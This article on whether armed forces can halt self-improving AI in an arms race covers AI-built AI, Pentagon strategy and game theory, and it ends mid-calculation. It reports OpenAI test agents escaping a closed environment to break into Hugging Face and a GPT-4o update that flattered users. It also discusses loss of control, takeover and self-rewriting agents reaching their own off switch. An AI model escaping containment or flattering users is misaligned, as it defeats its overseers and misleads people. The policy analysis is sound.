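# Can a military pause or withdraw self-improving AI during an arms race?

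## What self-improving military AI is, and what stopping it would involve

Self-improving military AI is AI that armed forces use and that AI helps make more capable, either before or after the military acquires it. Most of it today consists of commercial models that civilians also use to draft emails and write software. The companies that make these models now use each version extensively to help build the next.

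Governments, companies and scholars disagree about whether a state can stop developing or using such systems while it fears that its rivals will continue. Some argue that a state that stops alone disarms itself. Others argue that racing is self-defeating and that rivals can stop together. A third group relies on threats to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. Much of the disagreement is about practical questions, such as whether an army can still function without AI it has come to rely on, and whether anyone can verify what happens inside a rival's data centres.

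Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the US federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. A Pentagon document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot.

### AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI designing and building its own more capable successors with little or no human work. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, limits the term to systems that can design and develop their successors fully autonomously. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the term more broadly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI applies it to AI that helps develop more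 capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances.

In a statement that appears in *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI says it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" and adds that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. Both can be right because they define the term differently.

Building a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time) takes both engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which involves deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If a model speeds up this work, the next model arrives sooner and can speed it up further. People slow this loop wherever it still needs them. By Amdahl's law, a rule of thumb from computing, if a fraction p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If AI made four-fifths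 of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this kind of bottleneck, since its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

Anthropic's own measurements give the most detailed public picture of how much AI now contributes to building AI. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because the method misses some of Claude's lines, and it doesn't show what share of the total work Claude did. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated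 a fourfold gain in output from the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

Anthropic's staff also give each new model code that trains a small AI system and ask for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test is informative for comparing models on the same task, and it shows a very large improvement within a year. The 52-fold result doesn't measure how much faster real models could be trained, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has.

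Writing fast code to a fixed target is easier than judging what to do next in research. To test that judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the human researcher had gone off on a detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the human's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. These results depend heavily on the selection, because the human had chosen poorly in all 129 cases. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that models increasingly catch a researcher's wrong turns, but it is much weaker evidence that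 they can run the research.

One experiment comes closer to that. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor performs alone and how well the strong model performs when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

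*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August 2026. "Led" means that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. The share had been under 1% in February, and in August none of the measured work was fully autonomous, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The same report says that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and that Claude studied how staff had done them and rated the degree of automation. The figures are open to some doubt because Anthropic used its own product to assess that product's role.

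METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has since made an outside assessment. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Hardly anyone can check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Unless it has spies, a foreign government that wants to know how close an American company is to self-improving AI can read only the same redacted document.

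Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the increase. Anthropic wrote in a November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told reporters for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that there is a 60% or higher chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

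### What armed forces actually have

"Self-improving military AI" can mean a frontier model built largely by AI and then bought by an armed force, a fielded system that keeps learning from new data, or an agent that rewrites its own code. A halt would work differently in each case.

Militaries already use frontier models bought from companies. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to its staff, according to the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, through Palantir's targeting and planning platform, Maven, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points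 out that publicly released models underpin the Pentagon's systems, so an adversary can study the models without breaking into a military system. The companies improve these models and supply the armed forces with new versions; the models do not rebuild themselves in military use.

A system that learns in the field would adjust itself after deployment, using data from its sensors. Civilian spam filters and recommendation engines routinely do something similar. A weapon that did this could adapt when an enemy changed tactics, but once it had learned something new, it would no longer be quite the system that testers approved. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines in 2017 to develop the underlying techniques, but this was research rather than deployment of a weapon. Some of the best-known wartime uses of AI do not require learning in the field.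 Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, lists Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza and the reported use of AI by Russian and Ukrainian forces to guide drones. A system can do either job with settings that its makers fixed before deployment.

An AI agent is a program that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps. A self-rewriting agent also edits its own code or tools and keeps the edits that help. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and tests each new version on programming problems. The underlying model stays the same, and only the program around it changes. The Pentagon's Agent Network project is to develop agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.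 The project's public description doesn't mention agents that modify themselves, but it has a classified annex, so it is unclear from the public text whether the project includes them.

Nearly all published arguments about halting military AI concern frontier models that militaries buy. Their conclusions do not necessarily apply to a weapon that rewrites its own software, which might have no supplier to contact and no fixed version to restore.

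### Why armed forces want it faster

The clearest statement of military demand for AI is the six-page strategy memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". Seven projects are meant to set the pace. One of them, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute.

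Two passages concern self-improvement. In the first, Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. If AI companies work faster by letting AI build AI, the armed forces are therefore meant to benefit about a month later. In the second, Hegseth writes that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully behave as people intend. Defence ministers rarely state this trade-off so bluntly, and it amounts to deciding in advance to favour speed when a new model turns out to have faults.

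The memorandum often uses the words "race" and "arms race". An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up their forces in response to one another. It can start without an aggressor. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations make others less safe, so they arm as well, and the first state then takes their arming as proof that it was right to worry. AI fits this pattern well because the same model can schedule truck repairs or rank targets, and an outsider looking at a data centre cannot tell which it is doing. In a speech that Asianet Newsable reported, Hegseth justified the strategy by saying that America's adversaries were already running "a wartime arms race", and a planner in Beijing could quote the American memorandum to make the same case.

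Whether such rivals can stop depends partly on how each side ranks the possible outcomes, and game theorists distinguish two cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most prefers to race while the other halts, followed by a joint halt, a joint race, and halting alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer a joint halt to a joint race. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, the top two outcomes switch places, so each side prefers a joint halt to racing alone. Each side then wants to halt if it believes the other will, and the obstacle is doubt about the other's intentions.

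### Pause, rollback, withdrawal

"Halt" here means any deliberate stop. A pause is a temporary stop to developing more capable systems, while existing ones stay in use. OpenAI carried out a partial pause in 2026. Help Net Security reports that after what OpenAI called the "Hugging Face incident", the company suspended some of its reinforcement-learning work (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring.

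A rollback returns users of a system to an older, less capable version. In a civilian example from April 2025, OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model after an update made the model flatter users. OpenAI could do this quickly because it ran the service on its own machines and still had the old version. A military would also need a stored copy of the old version, and surrounding software that still worked with it.

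Withdrawal takes a system that is already in use out of service altogether, as the Pentagon undertook to do with Claude in 2026.

Who can order a pause or withdrawal depends on who controls the developer and the working copy of the system, and on the contract between those parties. For a frontier model that an armed force has bought, the possibilities are roughly as follows.

| Who orders it | Pause | Rollback | Withdrawal |
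|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Yes, by law, for every developer on its territory | Yes, by instructing the ministry | Yes, across all its agencies |
| Defence ministry | Only in its own programmes | Yes, if someone has kept a working older version | Yes, across the armed forces |
| Commander | No | Only where the command controls its own software | Within the command's own operations |
| Supplier | Yes, for its own models | Yes, if it runs the model on its own servers | Yes, if it runs the model and the contract allows it |

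A defence ministry that becomes worried can refuse new versions and keep the one it has, but it cannot stop the supplier from training the next model for other customers. Only the supplier itself or the government can do that. The supplier, in turn, has limited control over a model already in service. If the military runs its own copy, the supplier cannot shut it off. Hegseth's memorandum also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", which would leave a supplier little ground for objecting to a particular mission.

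The memorandum makes reversal easier in some ways and harder in others. Hegseth orders programme managers to buy modular systems, whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help. The purpose is faster upgrades, but a system that accepts a newer model will often accept an older one, or a competitor's. The 30-day rule makes reversal harder, because a rollback would leave units with the kind of outdated model that Hegseth forbids. The only passage on retiring AI capabilities bases such decisions mainly on usage and effect on the mission, so a popular and effective system would meet the main criteria for being kept even if it was unsafe.

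Learning and self-rewriting systems would need other procedures. If a system learns in the field, operators could pause its learning and keep the weapon in use, and a ministry or even a commander could order this. They could restore an earlier version only if someone had saved it before things went wrong. With a self-rewriting agent, operators would also have to keep the saved copies and the off switch where the agent could not edit them.

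A halt among rivals requires verification as well as each state's control over its own AI. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that the other side is keeping the agreement. Anthropic, for example, has said that it would expect to pause only if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Each party fears breakout, in which another party that promised to stop resumes development secretly or suddenly. States can try to make their promises more believable with a commitment mechanism, an arrangement that makes a promise difficult to break or harms the state that breaks it.

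How much a breakout would hurt depends on two lengths of time. Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped, and it depends heavily on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI). The response window is how long a state has to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. A leader that could restart its programme in six months risks fairly little by pausing if its rival needs two years to catch up and it notices the breakout early. If the rival needs only three months, the leader could still be restarting when the rival draws level.

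## The view that a state which stops alone disarms itself

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed, according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Pentagon officials disagreed, arguing that adversaries would gain ground if the United States slowed down, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026) in the Hungarian daily Népszava. The article cites remarks in Politico by Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, who thinks that winning the AI race is probably among the country's most important tasks, both economically and militarily, and that the United States must not lose it.

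The warnings that Meink was answering were about a different danger, that AI could escape human control. In July, software agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share data and models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said that a runaway AI could harm the Pentagon as easily as any other organisation, and that the department had so far avoided its responsibility to assess the risk. President Trump, who sided with the Pentagon, did address this danger, saying that advanced AI would stay under human control. Meink's reported remarks concern only what happens if America loses.

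Pentagon officials held this view well before AI did much to build AI. In May 2023, two months after an open letter called for a six-month pause, the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, said that some people "have advocated for taking a knee for six months" and answered "No" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). In his foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, Meink writes that "we must accelerate". Critics of the Pentagon often share the premise. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, attacked two of the administration's decisions on AI because of "the strategic importance of winning", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

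In a narrower dispute, the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model after the Pentagon banned the company's products. The agency was using it to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and to test whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026, first published in the New York Times) that shutting the model off would have been "unilateral disarmament". Few cases support the view better, because the tool already existed, it was useful for defence as well as attack, and China might have been months away from its own version.

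### The argument in steps

No official sets out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from their statements, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI may give the leading state a decisive advantage, meaning one that its rival cannot offset in time.
2. AI now helps to build AI, so even a small lead will grow.
3. A government cannot see clearly how far its rival has got.
4. A prudent government therefore assumes that the rival is carrying on, and carries on too.

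The usual model of this choice is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose states A and B each decide once whether to halt or race, without seeing the other's decision. Each values racing alone at 10, both halting at 6, both racing at 4 and halting alone at 0. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters for a single decision. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
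| **A halts** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B halts, A gets 6 by halting and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by halting and 4 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 4, although each would get 6 if both halted.

A's guess about B doesn't change A's best choice here. If B races with probability p, A can expect 10(1 − p) + 4p from racing and 6(1 − p) from halting. Racing is better by 4 for every value of p, so A should race even if it has perfect proof that B has stopped.

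The prisoner's dilemma fits badly with how officials and their allies talk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, opponents inside and outside the administration replied, "What about China?" In a prisoner's dilemma the answer would not matter. People who ask the question sincerely, and who would accept a halt if China halted too, have the preferences of a trust dilemma. The third and fourth steps of the argument, about what a government can see and what it should assume, matter only in that kind of dilemma.

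The model also leaves out time. States make this decision repeatedly, and a state that cheats this year may face retaliation next year. Suppose both sides halt until one of them races, after which both race for good. Keeping to the halt earns A 6 a year. Cheating earns 10 in the first year and 4 in every later one. If A values each year at a fraction d of the year before, the halt is worth keeping when 6/(1 − d) ≥ 10 + 4d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 2/3. A government that cares a fair amount about the future would meet that condition. But the calculation assumes that A's rival notices the cheating and can still respond. If AI offers such a decisive advantage that one year's head start settles the contest, the rival cannot retaliate later, and the single-decision table is the right one.

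### Would a lead be decisive?

John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The comparison supports the argument against stopping alone less than it seems to. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years, but that monopoly did not let it prevent the Soviet Union from testing its own in August 1949. A lead in AI is also harder for a state to keep to itself, because private companies build the models and sell them widely.

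The evidence from military use is mixed. Kane and Chaudhry write that the war with Iran showed AI to be "at the heart of American warfighting". But Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, found in November that some early results in the armed services had fallen short of the hype. Much of the use is clerical. According to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), Melissa Johnson, the chief buyer for US Special Operations Command, wants AI to reduce "the cognitive workload on mundane tasks". Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in the same article that both the warlike and the bureaucratic descriptions of military AI are true. An army that paused its paperwork software would lose some efficiency but would not be disarmed. The disarmament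 claim looks strongest for cyber operations, because a model that finds a flaw first can help its owner fix or exploit it.

The administration's own conduct raises a further doubt. A government that believed a rival's gains in AI could be decisive would presumably keep its best tools away from that rival. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling one of the last AI chips it could still offer in China. By July it had reversed the decision in return for a share of the revenue. The reversal was one of the two decisions Slotkin could not understand. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, replied that selling older chips might slow China's own production by making Chinese firms dependent on American technology. That policy makes sense in a long commercial rivalry, where dependence has years to build up, but much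 less sense if the next few months will be decisive.

### Does a small lead grow?

Self-improvement can enlarge a lead if each gain in capability makes the next one faster. If the leader doubles its capability every 12 months and a rival follows exactly the same path six months behind, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If better AI instead shortens the second doubling to 6 months and the third to 3, the ratio is still about 1.4 after 12 months, but it rises to 2 after 18 months and about 2.8 after 21. The ratio grows even though the rival stays six months behind, because a state can make more progress in six months than it could before.

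So the argument requires progress to keep accelerating, not just to stay fast. METR estimates that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did before, which gives this some support but can't show that the pace will double again.

The illustration also assumes that the rival has to make every discovery itself, when it could learn from the public models that Elbaum describes. It could do so by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Where distillation works well, each advance by the leader also helps the rival advance. A pause would then harm the leader less than the argument supposes, because the rival would soon run out of better models to copy. It would still have the existing models and its own researchers, though.

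The lead may also depend on how well each side uses AI, not only on whose model is best. An interviewee in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a three-month lead in model quality can soon vanish against a rival that puts AI to military use more effectively. Hegseth makes a similar argument in the Department of War memorandum, which treats "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He also lists American advantages that a pause in model development would not hand to China, including capital markets and operational data from two decades of combat. If Hegseth is right, the United States could stop training more capable models for a while and still compete on most of what the memorandum calls decisive. Withdrawing models from service would set it back far more, because it would give up the adoption itself.

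### Should a government assume the worst?

The claim that states cannot see each other's progress is probably the most secure part of the argument. But it also weakens the case for urgency, since a government that can't measure its rival's progress can't know that it is about to fall behind. Singh (2026) goes further in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, arguing that nobody outside the AI companies can tell who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them. Singh adds that the phrase "arms race" turns an unverifiable claim into an order nobody can question. The figures may still be accurate, but a defence ministry that buys from these companies has good reason to seek other evidence before it accepts their account of how close the race is.

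Remarks by Chinese officials in September gave some support to the Pentagon's view. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

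In the essay proposing the slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to freeze the American lead. Beijing's refusal is therefore good evidence that China would not follow an American slowdown on those terms, but little evidence of how it would answer an offer that bound both sides equally.

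There are signs of worry in Beijing too. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay that same weekend on six main risks from AI, including one to the political regime's security. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, says that China won't engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but seems "more interested in the case of AI". He attributes this to a capability gap that may favour the United States. The second half of the headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advises against counting the two leaders out either.

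A state deciding on its own can still reasonably assume that its rival will continue. None of these Chinese statements is a promise of restraint. But Beijing can assume the same about the United States.

### Scharre's objection: this is not an arms race

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, disputes the premise of this view in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon, and that armed forces are adopting it as they have adopted other such technologies.

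Scharre tests the term "arms race" against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. In an arms race, two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as normal, while growth in an arms race is above 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. The United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, but Scharre found that military AI fell far short of the one on spending. Bloomberg Government identified about $5 billion of American defence research and development on AI in the 2020 fiscal year, or roughly 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre later put the share at about 1%.

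Military AI has changed since 2021, when no armed force had a frontier model that could write most of its maker's code. By August 2026, according to a Pentagon official, the department had put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. Spending has also grown, though it is hard to say by how much. The $55 billion in The Cipher Brief's headline is eleven times the 2020 figure and would be about 5.5% of a trillion-dollar defence budget. But it combines AI with autonomous weapons, so it may include a lot of ordinary hardware and is not really comparable with the 2020 figure. A jump in one category also would not meet Wallace's threshold, which applies to a country's whole military budget and requires a rival's budget to be growing abnormally too.

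Private spending is a better reason to revise Scharre's conclusion. Scharre set it aside because most of it does not go into weapons. But Hegseth explicitly plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI. When a military buys the same models as everyone else, civilian investment raises its capability without appearing in the defence budget, so a test based on military budgets will miss much of the competition.

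If AI is like electricity, the harm a state does itself by stopping depends on how long it stops. Countries that industrialised late suffered heavily for it. Scharre notes that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but rose by only 7% in Russia, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. That took decades. By this comparison, a state that abandons AI for a generation is in serious trouble, while one that pauses for six months has lost very little. Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to doubt the comparison, because AI that designs better AI could open a gap much faster than electricity, which could not improve itself.

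Scharre also thinks that talk of a race is itself harmful, because it encourages armed forces to skip tests. Scharre's examples include the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. Scharre therefore advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", but Hegseth has not followed this advice.

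Scharre still doesn't recommend stopping. Scharre argues that the United States can acknowledge the dangers of military AI without giving it up, just as it can acknowledge the dangers of nuclear weapons or cyber operations without "unilateral disarmament" in those fields. The aim should be "to shape the character of the competition" through better testing, human control over combat operations and cooperative measures with rivals. Scharre and the Pentagon disagree about how fast to go and how much to test, but both think the United States should not drop out alone.

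### Which halts the argument rules out

Even if every step holds, the argument applies only to a state that stops while its rival continues. Both sides would prefer a joint halt, which scores 6 in the payoff table rather than 4, but they lack a way to trust each other to keep it. Amodei accepts this, saying that the proposed worldwide slowdown would "require cooperation with China". Someone who fears unilateral disarmament can consistently support such an agreement, and ought to want one that inspectors could check.

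Hegseth's stated goal is "Military AI Dominance", and a government that expects to dominate may prefer the race to any agreement. In the table, suppose A believes it will win a joint race and values that outcome at 7 instead of 4. A joint halt is still worth only 6, so A would reject it even if verification were perfect. Game theorists call this situation deadlock. This argument is separate from the one about disarmament and needs its own support, above all some reason to believe that A will win and that the AI it builds on the way will stay under its control. The possibility that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides would lower the value of racing in every version of the table.

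The argument is also weaker against small halts than against large ones. A payoff of 0 for halting alone fits a state that gives up something it cannot do without. That may be the case if it withdraws every frontier model from its armed forces while China keeps its own. It is not the case when a ministry refuses one faulty update, or goes back to last month's version of a targeting tool until engineers fix the new one. Nor is it the case when a state that is comfortably ahead briefly pauses training, though the size of the American lead is disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports a common American estimate of about six months, which is not a comfortable margin if progress is accelerating.

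## The view that racing is self-defeating and rivals can stop together

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. It argues that if those assumptions are true, the race is so dangerous that each side should prefer a joint halt to winning. This conflicts with the case against stopping alone, which treats winning as the best result a state can hope for. The title refers to proposals for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project in 2024.

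Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument therefore applies to pausing the development of more capable systems, and it gives an army little reason to withdraw the chatbots and targeting software it already uses. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses of AI are nearly impossible to tell apart.

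### The Manhattan Trap

As Katzke and Futerman reconstruct it, the case for racing needs two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons. If superintelligence arrived gradually, other states could keep up with the leader. The second is that governments understand how large that advantage would be, act rationally and put their own survival first. Governments that didn't grasp the importance of superintelligence wouldn't be racing to build it.

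If both assumptions hold, a government that sees a rival about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because foreign intelligence could hardly miss the construction and the electricity use. Rivals might hold back because they don't realise what is at stake, but then they are not racing and there is no need to beat them. They might also hold back because they expect to win, which means that the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. Protecting the research from spies would preserve the lead, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack.

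War is probably the most speculative part of the argument. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be a desperate act, and the United States did not bomb the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, even when it alone had atomic weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict, but a war game is mainly evidence of what its players find plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race could lead to war less deliberately, by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions and leaving them unsure who is ahead.

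The argument about losing control of AI is stronger because it uses the reasoning of those who favor racing. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make it both worse and more likely. A system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat its owner's. To leave all rivals behind, it would also have to improve extremely fast, for example through recursive self-improvement, giving its developers little time to test whether their methods of control still worked. Anyone who expects a six-month lead to become decisive because AI builds AI should also expect AI to change faster than people can check it.

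Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence would be much more vulnerable to a coup. The company, official or agency in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress and the courts as over foreign armies. A race adds to this danger because the work would be fast and secret. This should worry a democracy, but it may deter Beijing less. Autocrats who expect to control the system may even see such concentrated power as a benefit, although they would have to trust the people who run it.

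Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. Because mutual restraint is worth so much more than a mutual race, they argue, cooperation could make sense even if verification were far from perfect.

An example from proponents of this view shows why a state might race anyway. Suppose the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If the US considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the 20% chance to below 10% would reverse the decision, so a lot depends on how much each side distrusts the other.

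### From one dilemma to the other

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both halt, 2 if both race and 0 if it halts alone. Then they change one value at a time, which makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on.

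Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because of the dangers. Advocates of racing often hope to solve the technical problem of making AI behave as its makers intend. That would address only one of the five possible catastrophes the paper lists. The others are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Preventing these would depend largely on laws and international agreements, and faster AI does little to speed up legislation.

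Racing also leaves less time for technical safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. AI agents that do safety research could make up for some of the lost time, as Anthropic's experiment with a team of Claude agents suggests. But developers in a close race would be tempted to use those agents to build the next model instead.

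This first change does not end the prisoner's dilemma, so two governments can both dread the race and still race. Each does better by racing, whether its rival halts (4 versus 3) or races (1 versus 0).

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next question how much the winner would gain, and lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A rival that is only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and it might also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, and only level five would stop a determined effort by a major state. Even with the lower value, racing is never worse than halting, because it is equally good if the rival halts and better if the rival races.

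The trust dilemma appears only when they raise the value of a joint halt from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the dangers and might also make war less likely. This reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that rivals can make cooperation work, which is a large part of what advocates of racing deny.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a race can be self-fulfilling, since a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. In 2025 they thought that no race to AGI had begun, because governments invested little in the most advanced systems, talent moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum makes that view harder to defend, at least for the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider threats of sabotage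 a possible stopgap, but aren't sure that the benefits outweigh the danger of escalation.

### How much danger is enough?

None of these payoffs includes an explicit probability of disaster. One can be added to the original prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 10, a joint halt 6, a joint race 4 and halting alone 0. Suppose racing leads, with probability p, to a disaster that both sides value at −20, whoever causes it. The −20 is invented, like the other numbers.

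A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. This is less than the 6 it would get from a joint halt when p exceeds 4/30, or about 13%. Above that level, a state that is sure its rival has stopped does better by stopping too.

If the rival is racing, the better choice depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose it doesn't, and the total risk is p whether one side races or both do. Racing is then worth 4 − 24p and halting −20p, so racing is better by 4(1 − p), which is positive unless disaster is certain. The game is therefore a trust dilemma when p is above 13%. The payoffs when p is 20% are as follows, with A's first.

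| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −4 | −0.8, −0.8 |

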